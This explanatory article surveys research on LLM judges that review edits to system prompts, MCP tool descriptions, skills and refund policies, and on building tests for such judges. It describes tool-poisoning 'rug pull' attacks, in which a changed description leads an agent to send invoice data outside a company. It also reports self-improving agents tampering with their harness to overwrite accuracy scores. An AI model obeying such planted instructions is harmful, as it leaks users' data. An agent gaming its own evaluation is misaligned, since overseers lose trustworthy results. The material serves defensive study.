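# Can language models reliably judge whether a change to a natural-language specification is benign?

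## What a change reviewer is asked to do

A natural-language specification is a text in ordinary language that tells a language model or a person how to act. Examples include a chatbot's instructions, a company's refund policy, a contract, and the paragraph that explains a software tool to an AI agent (a language model that can take actions as well as write). People keep editing these texts after they are approved, and even a small edit can change what a model does. If "ask the customer before cancelling an order" becomes "ask the customer before cancelling a large order", a model that follows the text will start cancelling small orders without asking.

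Before an edit is used, a reviewer compares the approved text with the proposed text and decides whether the change is benign. The reviewer can be a language model, and a model in this role is the judge. The model or person that later acts on the text is the executor.

### The texts and who acts on them

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message. A reviewer who checks only its safety rules is checking a small part of the text. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed by outsiders, from 62 vendors. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Across all the prompts, a classifier put about 58 percent of the words under tools and protocols and about 5 percent under safety policy. The classifier is imprecise (it got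 35 of 48 passages right in a check), but the gap is wide. Among lines with wording such as NEVER or MUST NOT, 639 concerned tool use, 478 file editing and code safety, and 56 harmful content.

Policies and contracts predate language models, and people usually apply them, such as staff, customers and, ultimately, courts. A model also applies them when a company's support assistant answers questions from its refund policy.

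A tool description tells an agent what a piece of software does and when to call it. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the protocol's three parts as hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It runs clients, each of which maintains a connection to one server, the program that offers the tools.

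The client sends the server a tools/list request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, each definition contains a name, an input schema, an optional description and other optional fields. The host puts these definitions into the model's context (the text available to the model when it answers), and the model uses them to choose which tool to call. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined the code of twelve agent frameworks and found no deliberate check between the server and the model. The description enters the context word for word. The input schema can also contain a description of each parameter, which the model reads, so a reviewer who compares only the main description field can miss an instruction in the schema.

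The per-tool descriptions that reach the model are easy to confuse with the "description" field in the public registry where people find MCP servers, which holds a blurb of at most 100 characters. Bharti (2026) points out in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* that these are different texts.

A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published format, requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md and allows scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic's engineers explain that the agent loads this material in stages. At startup, it puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt. It loads the body of SKILL.md when it decides to use the skill, and the other files only when a task needs them. The effect of an edit therefore depends on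 where it is made. A change to the description, which can run to 1,024 characters, affects every session, because the agent uses the description to decide when the skill applies. A change to a reference file may have no effect until a task requires that file, and a judge that receives only SKILL.md will never see the change.

### Who can change an approved text

The company that runs a product is usually the one that can change its system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that the company periodically updates the prompt in its Claude apps, and that these updates do not apply to developers who use the model through its API. Within a company, anyone with access to the file may be able to edit it. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) calls for access control, so that every edit has an authorised author and leaves a trace. The owner of a policy can normally rewrite it alone. Changing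 a contract normally requires the consent of both sides, although many standard terms let one side amend them on notice.

Skills are shared and updated under looser controls. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) covers 84,200 skills from public GitHub repositories, each with a revision history. Anyone with commit access to such a repository can rewrite the skill. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skills can also come in plugins from an online catalogue. Automatic updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official catalogues and off for third-party ones. After an update, the user sees the plugin's name and the command that loads the new version, but not the changed wording. The next session loads the new version even if the user doesn't run the command.

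The operator of an MCP server writes the definitions of its tools and can change them. A user who installed a tool may not learn of a change, partly because of the protocol and partly because of how clients handle consent. *ETDI*, a proposal for securing MCP (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), observes that clients often tie the user's approval to the tool's name. A typical client does not recheck the whole definition at each call, so a change that keeps the same name triggers no new approval request.

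The protocol has a change notice, but it is weak. A server that supports the notice "should" send it, which in standards language is weaker than "must", and only to clients that have subscribed. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send any type of notice that the client has not requested. The notice goes to the client software, which discards its stored copy of the tool list and fetches a new one. Without a notice, the client fetches the list again when its copy expires, which takes five minutes in an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation. Either way, the new description can reach the model without a person seeing it. The protocol's rules on tools recommend that a human be able to refuse a tool call, but they do not require that the person be asked again when a description changes.

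Bhatt and colleagues call the attack that exploits this a "rug pull", in which a provider wins approval for a harmless tool and then alters it. Microsoft's incident response team gives a hypothetical example. A finance department approves a third-party tool that checks suppliers' bank details. Later, a developer pushes an update that keeps the tool's name and user-facing summary but adds instructions to its description, telling the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next request. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent follows these instructions and sends the invoice summary outside the company. Microsoft advises reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to system prompts.

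That advice requires a copy of the old description, which the public MCP registry does not contain. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved their network address to a different host while keeping their registered name. Anyone who wants a judge to compare versions of a tool description has to save the approved version when it is approved.

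### What the judge receives and returns

A program can tell for certain whether a text has changed by comparing it with a saved copy. Bhatt and colleagues propose storing a hash of each approved definition, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. A hash doesn't show whether a change matters, so the judge has to decide that.

The judge gets the approved text and the proposed one. It may also get a diff, which is an automatic list of the words or lines added, removed or replaced, and the author's stated reason for the change. A diff saves the judge from searching for the edits, but it can leave out the surrounding text that gives an edit its meaning. The stated reason may explain an odd-looking edit, but it comes from the person whose edit is under review. The judge then approves or flags the change, usually with a short explanation.

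*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar arrangement, but using short explanatory passages instead of instructions. In one case, the altered version changed a mineral's water content from "roughly" 1.5 percent to "exactly" 1.5 percent. Each judge saw the source and three candidate versions and had to "assess whether each candidate preserves the meaning", giving a verdict and a brief explanation for each. Preserving meaning is a narrower test than being harmless. Of 960 planned calls to the judges, 36 produced no usable verdict because the output hit a length limit, failed a format check or broke off. A working review process needs a rule for these failures, because letting the change through by default would approve some harmful edits.

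### Three set-ups that give different answers

Researchers base their claims that a model can or cannot "detect" harmful text on quite different tasks. Kaliutau's judges saw both versions. In other studies, the judge or a simpler program sees only the new version and looks for anything suspicious. In a third group, an executor runs the text and its behavior is judged.

Suppose a support assistant's instructions include the line "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval", and an edit deletes it. A judge that sees both versions can spot the deletion. A judge that sees only the new version has no reason to flag it, since the remaining text is an ordinary set of instructions with no refund limit. Running the assistant would expose the gap only if a test conversation involved a large refund. However, a good reader of the new version alone might well catch an instruction to send invoices to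 a stranger.

Shaikh and Montaruli's study contains two of the three set-ups, with the same 45 attack scenarios in each. Their scanner checks tool metadata against fixed patterns, with no earlier version for comparison. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and 7.2 percent of 125 harmless descriptions. In the main experiment, they executed the attacks across 12 frameworks and 18 models, using a decoy server to record any stolen data. The attacks succeeded 22.9 percent of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon Nova Pro. A verdict based on one model's behaviour may therefore not hold for another model that reads the same text.

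Behaviour can also change when there is no new version to review. *ProbeID* (2026) reports that reinstalling four MCP servers at the same version numbers changed how three of their tools behaved. An updated dependency is a plausible cause, but the researchers had not recorded which version of it they started with.

A judge's success rate in one set-up is poor evidence of how well it will do in another. For someone who plans to show a judge both the old and new text, the best place to start is with studies that did the same.

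### Counting the errors

The measures of error are easiest to see on invented numbers. Suppose 100 changes arrive, 10 of them harmful, and the judge sorts them like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign changes | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of submitted changes that are harmful (here 10 percent). Recall is the share of harmful changes that the judge flags (8 of 10, or 80 percent). The 2 it approves are misses, which Kaliutau calls false approvals. The false alarm rate is the share of benign changes that the judge flags (9 of 90, or 10 percent). Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful (8 of 17, or 47 percent).

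Recall and the false alarm rate describe the judge on a given kind of material. Precision depends on the base rate as well:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

When 1 percent of changes are harmful, the same judge's precision drops from 47 percent to about 7 percent. Its error rates haven't changed, but it now reviews far more benign changes for every harmful one and still wrongly flags a tenth of them.

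The meaning of a published miss rate depends on its denominator. Kraishan, who also scanned the servers' code for security weaknesses, reports a "miss rate" of 1.7 percent: 2 of the 120 files the scanner had passed contained a real problem. The equivalent in the table is 2 harmful changes among 83 approved, or 2.4 percent, but the same judge approved 20 percent of the harmful changes. A buyer who mistook the 2.4 percent for the share of harmful changes approved would badly overrate the product.

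### Four questions about a judge

The judge has to notice the change, and a one-word edit in a 5,000-word prompt is easy to miss, especially if the author has also reworded the paragraphs around it.

A change reviewer has to notice a change and also judge correctly how much it matters. One of Kaliutau's passages contained the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected this edit when it was the only change, but approved it when the rest of the passage was also reworded. Its explanation for the approval mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". A diff would not have helped, because the model had already found the edit. A short checklist of things to compare, including frequency, led the same model to reject the same passage.

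A change reviewer should accept harmless changes, since a judge that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. The judges in Kaliutau's experiment accepted 909 of 924 harmless candidates, but this was an easy test because those candidates differed from the source only in a heading. Real benign edits reorder sentences, cut repetition and swap one term for another, and they can look much like harmful ones.

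The text of a change might sway the language model judging it. The poisoned description in Microsoft's scenario presented its demand for invoices as a requirement of fraud detection. Its author wrote that justification to persuade a language model, and the judge is also a language model reading the same words.

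## Deciding what counts as benign

Testing a judge requires an answer key, which depends on what "benign" means. Suppose a company's support assistant follows this rule: "Refunds over $200 must be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges." The finance director asks a colleague to raise the limit to $500 and tidy the wording. The table grades five edits the colleague might make, each on its own, by three standards. An edit is benign by the meaning standard if the new text means the same as the old, by the behaviour standard if the executor (here, the support assistant) acts as it did before, and by the authorisation standard if its author had permission to make it.

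| Edit | New text | Same meaning? | Same behaviour? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Refunds above $200 must be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges. | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| "Must" to "should" | Refunds over $200 should be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges. | No | Depends on the executor | No |
| Moved exception | Except for duplicate charges, refunds over $200 must be approved by a manager. | Yes | Probably | Yes |
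| Deleted exception | Refunds over $200 must be approved by a manager. | No | Not for duplicate charges over $200 | No |
| New limit | Refunds over $500 must be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges. | No | Not for refunds between $200 and $500 | Yes |

The same five verdicts can score differently under each standard. Suppose a judge flags "should", the deleted exception and the new limit, and approves the other two edits. By the meaning standard, all five verdicts are correct. By the authorisation standard, the judge has raised one false alarm (the new limit) on three benign edits. Applying the behaviour standard requires running the assistant. If the assistant treats "should" exactly like "must" but starts sending duplicate charges to a manager once the exception moves to the front, the judge has caught two of three harmful edits and wrongly flagged one of two benign ones.

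### Does the new text mean the same?

Kaliutau describes comparing two texts by looking for a situation that the original permits and the new version rules out. A reviewer comparing instructions should also look for situations that the original rules out and the new version permits. The old refund rule lets the assistant refund a $300 duplicate charge by itself, but the version without the exception does not. The old rule also stops the assistant from refunding $300 for a broken lamp without a manager. The version with "should" leaves it some room to do so, and the version with the $500 limit plainly allows it. The version with "above" and the version with the moved exception allow the same refunds as the old rule.

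The same method catches bad synonyms. If the colleague had replaced "duplicate charges" with "repeated charges", a $300 monthly subscription fee might qualify, and the assistant could refund it on its own.

Deleting the exception makes the rule stricter, so the change is easy to underrate. A reviewer who watches only for loosened rules will approve it, and customers whom the company charged twice will have to wait for a manager.

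Changes to verbs of obligation are harder to grade. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), "should" commonly gives a recommendation, "must" marks a strong obligation, often in a formal tone, and "need to" often presents a requirement as part of a task. Replacing "must" with "need to" can therefore change the tone while keeping the broad sense of necessity. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that replacing "must" or "have to" with weaker verbs such as "recommend" and "suggest" often made GPT-4o and other models much less likely to infer an obligation, even where a real duty existed. That finding may not carry over to newer models, or to "should", which is closer in strength to "must" than "suggest" is.

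The meaning standard suits edits that are meant only to reword a specification. It is useless for updates that are meant to change the specification's meaning, because under it they all count as harmful.

### Does the executor behave the same?

Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, apply the behaviour standard to agents that rewrite their own skills. Their system builds tests from a skill's past runs and repairs or rejects a rewrite that fails them. They prefer testing behaviour to comparing texts because similar texts can produce different behaviour. In one of their examples, a skill searches for passages, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. An edit installs a better ranking method but silently drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same as long as a search returns no duplicates, so anyone who checks only those answers will call the edit harmless.

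Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a change made a specification better or worse. If a rewritten skill gives an answer known to be correct and an old test rejects it, Yi and colleagues' system retires the test so that it doesn't block the fix, but someone still has to supply the correct answer.

A verdict about how a change affects behaviour also applies only to the model that was tested. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares how five models applied 56 written rules for AI conduct. For two of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85 percent of scenarios. Those two rules were vague (one concerns a desire "solely for humanity's benefit"), and a refund limit leaves much less room for interpretation. Still, if a specification says that an assistant "should" involve a manager, one model may always do so while another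 skips that step when a customer is in a hurry. A company therefore has to repeat the test when it replaces the model behind its assistant.

Some tools don't clearly separate changes in meaning from changes in behaviour. In *TextReg* (2026), a model compares two versions of a prompt and labels a change "style only" if it affects wording or formatting "with no behavioral impact", which the model has to predict from the text. In *PRISM-X* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the changes that 248 people made to a system prompt. Its category for wording-only edits covers those that leave the *intended* behaviour essentially unchanged, so an edit with an unintended effect would still fit.

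### Did the author have permission?

The law on cheques and promissory notes offers a model for the authorisation standard. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-407* defines an alteration, in part, as an unauthorised change that purports to modify a party's obligation. The colleague's new limit is not an alteration under that definition, because the director asked for it. The synonym would not be one even without a request, because it doesn't modify any obligation. The switch to "should" and the deleted exception are both alterations.

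The author's motive plays no part in deciding whether an alteration took place. Fraud affects only the consequences. A fraudulent alteration generally releases the party whose obligation it affects, while after any other alteration the document remains enforceable on its original terms. A change reviewer also has good reason to ignore motive.

A revision meant to preserve a law's meaning can still change it. Texas law directs legislative drafters to reorganise old statutes without altering their "sense, meaning, or effect", as House Research Organization's *Interpretation and application of nonsubstantive recodification bills* (2009) explains. The 1981 Tax Code was meant to be a revision of this kind, but according to Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001), an omission by the drafters changed who could apply for a sales tax refund. In *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander* (Owen,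 1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that a customer who had paid the tax to a seller could claim it back from the state without first getting the seller to transfer its refund rights. The court applied the code as written, even though the legislature had repeatedly stated that it intended no change of substance.

Supporters of a 2009 bill wanted courts to disregard accidental changes in such revisions, arguing that experts draft and check the revisions. Opponents answered that citizens must be able to rely on a statute's plain wording. Whichever side is right about courts, a support assistant normally has only the new text in its context and no record of what the editor meant.

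Intent is also hard to observe. An honest colleague and a fraudster can delete the same exception, and both can describe the edit as tidying. Once a reviewer has flagged the edit, knowing the intent helps in deciding whether to correct a mistake or open an investigation.

For a judge that only reads, the most workable definition is that a change is benign if it alters no obligations, or if someone with authority requested each alteration. The judge therefore needs to see the request as well as the two texts. The request should come from the finance director, because the colleague's own edit is under review. A reviewer who establishes that the meaning is the same still doesn't know how the assistant will behave afterwards.

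### Equal meaning, different verdicts

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave models a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent's conduct was safe. They then reworded the policy and asked again about the same record. They call the models safety judges, but the models are executors in the sense used here, because they applied a policy and never compared two policies or classified an edit.

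The policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as facilitating fraud and sharing user data without authorisation. Another model, GPT-5.4-thinking, rewrote it in five ways. Three were meant to keep the meaning, by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. The other two were meant to shift it slightly, by turning "must not" into "should avoid" or by describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct.

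Three annotators compared the original and reworded policies on six dimensions, rating each as preserved, weakened or broken. The refund rule shows what each one covers:

- Force is how strongly the rule binds. "Should" weakens it.
- Scope is the set of actions that the rule covers. A $500 limit takes out refunds between $200 and $500.
- The exception set is the list of cases that escape the rule, with their triggers. Deleting "except for duplicate charges" empties it.
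- Burden of proof is who has to justify an action. "Except for charges that the customer proves to be duplicates" puts it on the customer.
- The default rule is what happens when the facts are uncertain, for instance when the assistant can't tell whether a charge is a duplicate.
- The implied threshold is how serious something has to be before it counts as a violation. "Refunds well over $200" would raise it.

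A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators rated all six dimensions as preserved.

Models sometimes give different answers to an identical request, so Weng and colleagues subtracted this random variation:

excess flip rate = P(verdict changes when the policy is reworded) − P(verdict changes when nothing is reworded)

They estimated the second term by running each original request three times and counting how often pairs of runs disagreed. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable model, because it changed 7 to 9 percent of its verdicts under each kind of rewrite. But its verdicts also disagreed 6.8 percent of the time when the request was identical.

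The 500 cases came from two public collections of agent records with human safety labels. Of these, 300 came from ASSEBench, half clear and half ambiguous, and 200 came from R-Judge. A case was clear if its human labels were the same under a strict and a lenient reading. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 cases, and the other models judged smaller samples. Four of the five models were small and cheap, and the fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was a frontier model. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of cases, and the three middle columns give excess flip rates.

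| Model | Cases | Identical runs disagree | Exception moved | All equivalent rewrites | "Must not" to "should avoid" | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 35.0 |
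| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0 |

Moving exceptions changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond random variation. This is the paper's headline figure, though Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4 percent when only the sentence structure changed. Weng and colleagues had decided in advance that an excess above 5 percent would matter in practice. Moving exceptions exceeded that threshold in three models, but only Gemini 3 Flash exceeded it across all equivalent rewrites.

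In one clear case, an agent had republished public health material, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 also answered "safe" in all three runs under the original policy. It answered "unsafe" after the synonyms were substituted into the policy, and again after the exception was moved, citing copyright both times.

The last column comes from a separate test on 200 cases per model, without the correction for random variation. The strict policy used absolute language and included an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one used qualified language and favoured "safe". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of the small models' verdicts. Of those 398 changes, 397 went from unsafe to safe, so the models clearly respond to what a policy requires.

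Weng and colleagues conclude that models react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". That overstates the similarity for the full switch, which changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite. The conclusion does fit the single edit from "must not" to "should avoid", which had a smaller measured effect than moving an exception in all four small models, although the gap is clearly larger than the margin of error only for DeepSeek-V3.2. A company's refund assistant could therefore change more when an exception is moved, which keeps the rule's meaning, than when "must not" becomes "should avoid", which alters it.

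The paper also reports that between 18 and 43 percent of the small models' flips occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of flips, not of cases, and includes random flips. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, yet 31 percent of its flips are in this group, and the paper rates it "Fragile" on that basis alone. If its flips had been spread at random across the five kinds of rewrite, about 40 percent would have been in this group, because three of the five kinds are equivalent and two-thirds of the labelled cases in its sample were clear. The excess flip rate on clear cases is better evidence. It ranged from 2.7 to 6.5 percent in the small models and was statistically distinguishable from zero in each.

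A good result on one policy may not carry over to another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the small models to the most sensitive, with an excess flip rate of 6.1 percent.

Other experiments found similar effects. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested pairs of rules for support conversations that had the same meaning but different wording. Some pairs stated a rule as a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and as a requirement followed by an exception, while others used positive and negated wordings. Six low-cost models changed their verdict in 11 to 15 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 0 to 3.5 percent. These rates include random variation, and Claude drafted all the test materials without human review. *JudgeSense* (2026), which does compare each model with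 its own repeated answers, reports that rewording a request reduced agreement on all four tasks across 25 models. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), merely renumbering the levels of a scoring guide shifted every model's scores to some degree.

By contrast, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that paraphrasing part of the input did not detectably change how accurately GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 identified the step at which an agent went wrong. At least 239 of 285 answers stayed the same in every comparison, and about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This is reassuring for average accuracy on a benchmark, but less so when individual answers matter, such as decisions about customers' refunds.

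Results from GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that stronger models handle rewording better. Two models are weak evidence, though, and companies often run support assistants on cheaper models.

Meaning can also change without any effect on behaviour. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion by which a model graded answers to health questions, which should have reversed its verdicts too. The verdict reversed for only 16.8 percent of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2 percent of those written by LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. Even so, a harmful edit can pass a behaviour test because the executor made little use of the rule even before the edit.

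### How far people agree

A judge's measured accuracy is only as trustworthy as the labels it is scored against. Weng and colleagues' annotators unanimously accepted 97 percent of the equivalent rewrites on first reading, and the researchers replaced the rest until all passed. That acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the annotators could detect changes in meaning, because someone who rated every dimension of every pair as preserved would have accepted 100 percent.

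The deliberately shifted rewrites are a harder test, and the annotators rated 30 percent of them as preserving all six dimensions. Either the rewriting model had failed to shift the meaning or the annotators had missed the shift. A judge that agreed with the annotators on every pair would approve that 30 percent, so its recall would be 70 percent if an experimenter counted every shifted rewrite as harmful.

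The paper also reports a kappa of 0.64 for annotators' agreement on which agent records were clear or ambiguous, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. This figure does not measure agreement on whether two policies were equivalent.

Even unanimous approval can be too lenient. The original clause in the paper's example forbids an agent to share private information "without verified authorization". The version with a moved exception adds that sharing with authorisation "is acceptable". The original never granted that permission, so a lawyer might object to calling the change benign. Some of the flips that Weng and colleagues count as errors may be reasonable responses to such differences.

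Other researchers also found borderline cases. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, human reviewers rated 56 of 60 paraphrases as equivalent and 4 as slightly different. Kaliutau reviewed 24 rewrites that were each supposed to contain one planted edit and found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them.

Some of this disagreement comes from what readers want. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites legal research from 2010 which found that readers' policy preferences affect whether they call a text ambiguous. A finance officer who wants fewer refunds and a support manager who wants faster ones may disagree about whether "duplicate charges" was ever clear. If they can't agree on whether an edit to those words is benign, the judge should not be scored on that edit.

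## Building a test with known answers

Real edits don't come labeled as benign or harmful. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 changes that developers had made to prompts in 243 public software projects. They had a language model pick out the changes that made a prompt contradict itself, and it flagged 205. Two of the researchers reviewed those and confirmed 15, about 7 percent. They did not check the other 1,057, so nobody knows how many contradictions the model missed.

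An experimenter who plants a harmful edit knows the right answer in advance. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) planted such edits on a large scale in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They studied agents that rewrite their own harness, the program that calls the language model, runs its tools and records its results. Such an agent tries changes to its harness and keeps those that raise its score, but a change can also raise the score by cheating. In the paper's opening example, two lines in a mostly harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. Wang and colleagues call this harness tampering, a term that also covers edits that break an integrity rule, such as a limit on which data the agent may read.

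### Start from real changes

A planted edit is too easy to find if it is the only change in the text. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted their edits among recorded changes from three self-improving systems. Each judge received the complete diff and the earlier version of every changed file.

Prose specifications have usable histories too. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), 59 to 67 percent of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). These histories also show which kinds of edit are common. Tafreshipour and colleagues classified prompt edits and found that 30 percent added something, 26 percent modified the meaning, 17 percent only changed the wording and 9 percent removed something. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), adding and modifying instructions were again the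 most frequent changes. A test set made mainly of deletions would therefore leave out most of the kinds of edit that a judge would have to assess in practice.

### Plant a harmful edit and its benign twin

For each recorded change, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits, guided by real tampering that the researchers had found by hand. One edit in each pair breaks a specified obligation. The other is benign: it goes in the same place and seems to serve the same purpose, but breaks no obligation.

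The same can be done with the refund policy. Suppose a colleague's real change adds a section on gift cards. The experimenter makes two copies of it and, in each, appears to shorten the rule "Refunds over $200 must be approved by a manager, except for duplicate charges":

- Harmful edit: "Staff must approve refunds over $200, except for duplicate charges."
- Benign twin: "A manager must approve refunds over $200, except for duplicate charges."

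A judge that flags every edit, or every edit near a spending limit, catches the harmful edit but also flags its benign twin.

The twin also stops a judge from scoring well just by recognising a model's style, which could happen if a model wrote the harmful edits and people wrote the benign ones. Wang and colleagues trained fastText, a simple word-based classifier, on a separate part of their data, and it sorted only 56.2 percent of the test edits correctly. Without this protection, surface features can reveal many of a test set's labels. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. These reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in public test sets for judges, and 99.6 percent in a set whose labels depended on how each text had been generated. Anyone building a test can easily run the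 same check, and should rewrite the pairs if a simple classifier does well.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in the harness benchmark and was also one of the judges, so it may have had an advantage. It had the highest recall of any model when it had to find the edits, but it came only fourth when the researchers pointed them out. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using different model families to write, check and judge their edits.

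### Check that the labels are right

A planted edit may not do what the experimenter intended. In code, running the program usually shows whether it does, but even that can mislead. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) assembled 120 pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs, written as code and confirmed by simulation. Inspection showed that six of the "faulty" designs worked and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the judges had supposedly missed.

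People have to check edits to prose, and benign edits need the most checking. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, and three annotators labelled each edit without knowing its purpose. The majority agreed with the intended label for 246 of the 288 edits meant to change a claim's meaning, but for only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it. One problem was padding such as "as is well known", which looks like filler but asserts something new. The researchers revised the generating model's instructions three times, but the padding continued, so they used a program to reject edits containing any phrase on a fixed list. The share of padded sentences that annotators thought had changed in meaning then fell from 67 to 11 percent.

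The original text may also contain faults. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) penalizes a model for a false alarm when it finds a flaw that was in the code before the bugs were planted. An experimenter can avoid this by scoring only the planted edits and their twins, and having a person review anything else the model flags.

### Add obvious controls

A few cases should be so easy that any working judge gets them right. Besides the version that changed only a heading, Kaliutau included one that directly contradicted the source. Before running the test, he required each judge to accept at least 90 percent of the heading changes and at most 5 percent of the contradictions. The judges rejected every contradiction, but GLM 5.3 Flash narrowly failed on the heading changes in one condition, accepting 69 of 77. For the refund policy, the easy cases could be a corrected typo and a sentence that lets anyone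 refund any amount.

A failed control often comes from a fault such as a cut-off file or a misread verdict. Controls don't belong in the main score because they are easy cases and inflate it. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, planted defects in software design diagrams and asked models to compare the diagrams with written descriptions. The models caught 98 percent of properties borrowed from an unrelated subject but only 62 percent of missing properties. An average over both would depend mainly on how many defects of each kind the experimenter had planted.

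### Hold out a set and repeat the calls

If the judge's instructions are reworded until it catches every planted edit, the judge has been fitted to the test. Some cases should therefore be set aside and used only once the instructions are final. Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that evaluation tools rarely separate cases this way. The cases should be split by document, because two edits to the same refund policy can share wording that helps the judge.

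Repeating each call shows how much of a result is due to chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each, at the setting meant to make their output most repeatable. Between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of verdicts still flipped between runs, depending on the model and the test. For the main judge, the flip rate was about 40 percent on cases where its verdict varied at all. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6 percent and found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to reliably match the result of 50.

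Majority voting won't correct a mistake that a model makes consistently. When Mahmud took five samples from each of three models, 93 to 94 percent of cases got the same verdict every time, and majority voting didn't improve accuracy. If the judge will run only once per change in practice, the relevant miss rate is the average over single runs.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so when harmful cases are rare, it mostly measures how the judge treats benign ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 cases, 83 of which are safety violations. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for a judge that approves everything.

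| | Harmful cases flagged | Benign cases flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 90% | 75% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 83 | 0 of 917 | 92% | 50% |

The useless judge has the highest accuracy but the lowest balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of benign cases approved.

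Even balanced accuracy does not show which way a judge errs, and the direction varies from task to task. Mahmud's judges rejected correct designs more than five times as often as they missed faults. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checking feedback on students' programs recognised over 96 percent of valid answers but under 25 percent of invalid ones. A report on a judge should therefore give recall and the false alarm rate separately.

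Twins also make it possible to measure pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge gets both edits right. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 25 percent. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8 percent of Mahmud's faulty designs, but it also rejected 58.8 percent of the correct ones, so its pair accuracy was 40.4 percent.

### Putting an interval on a small sample

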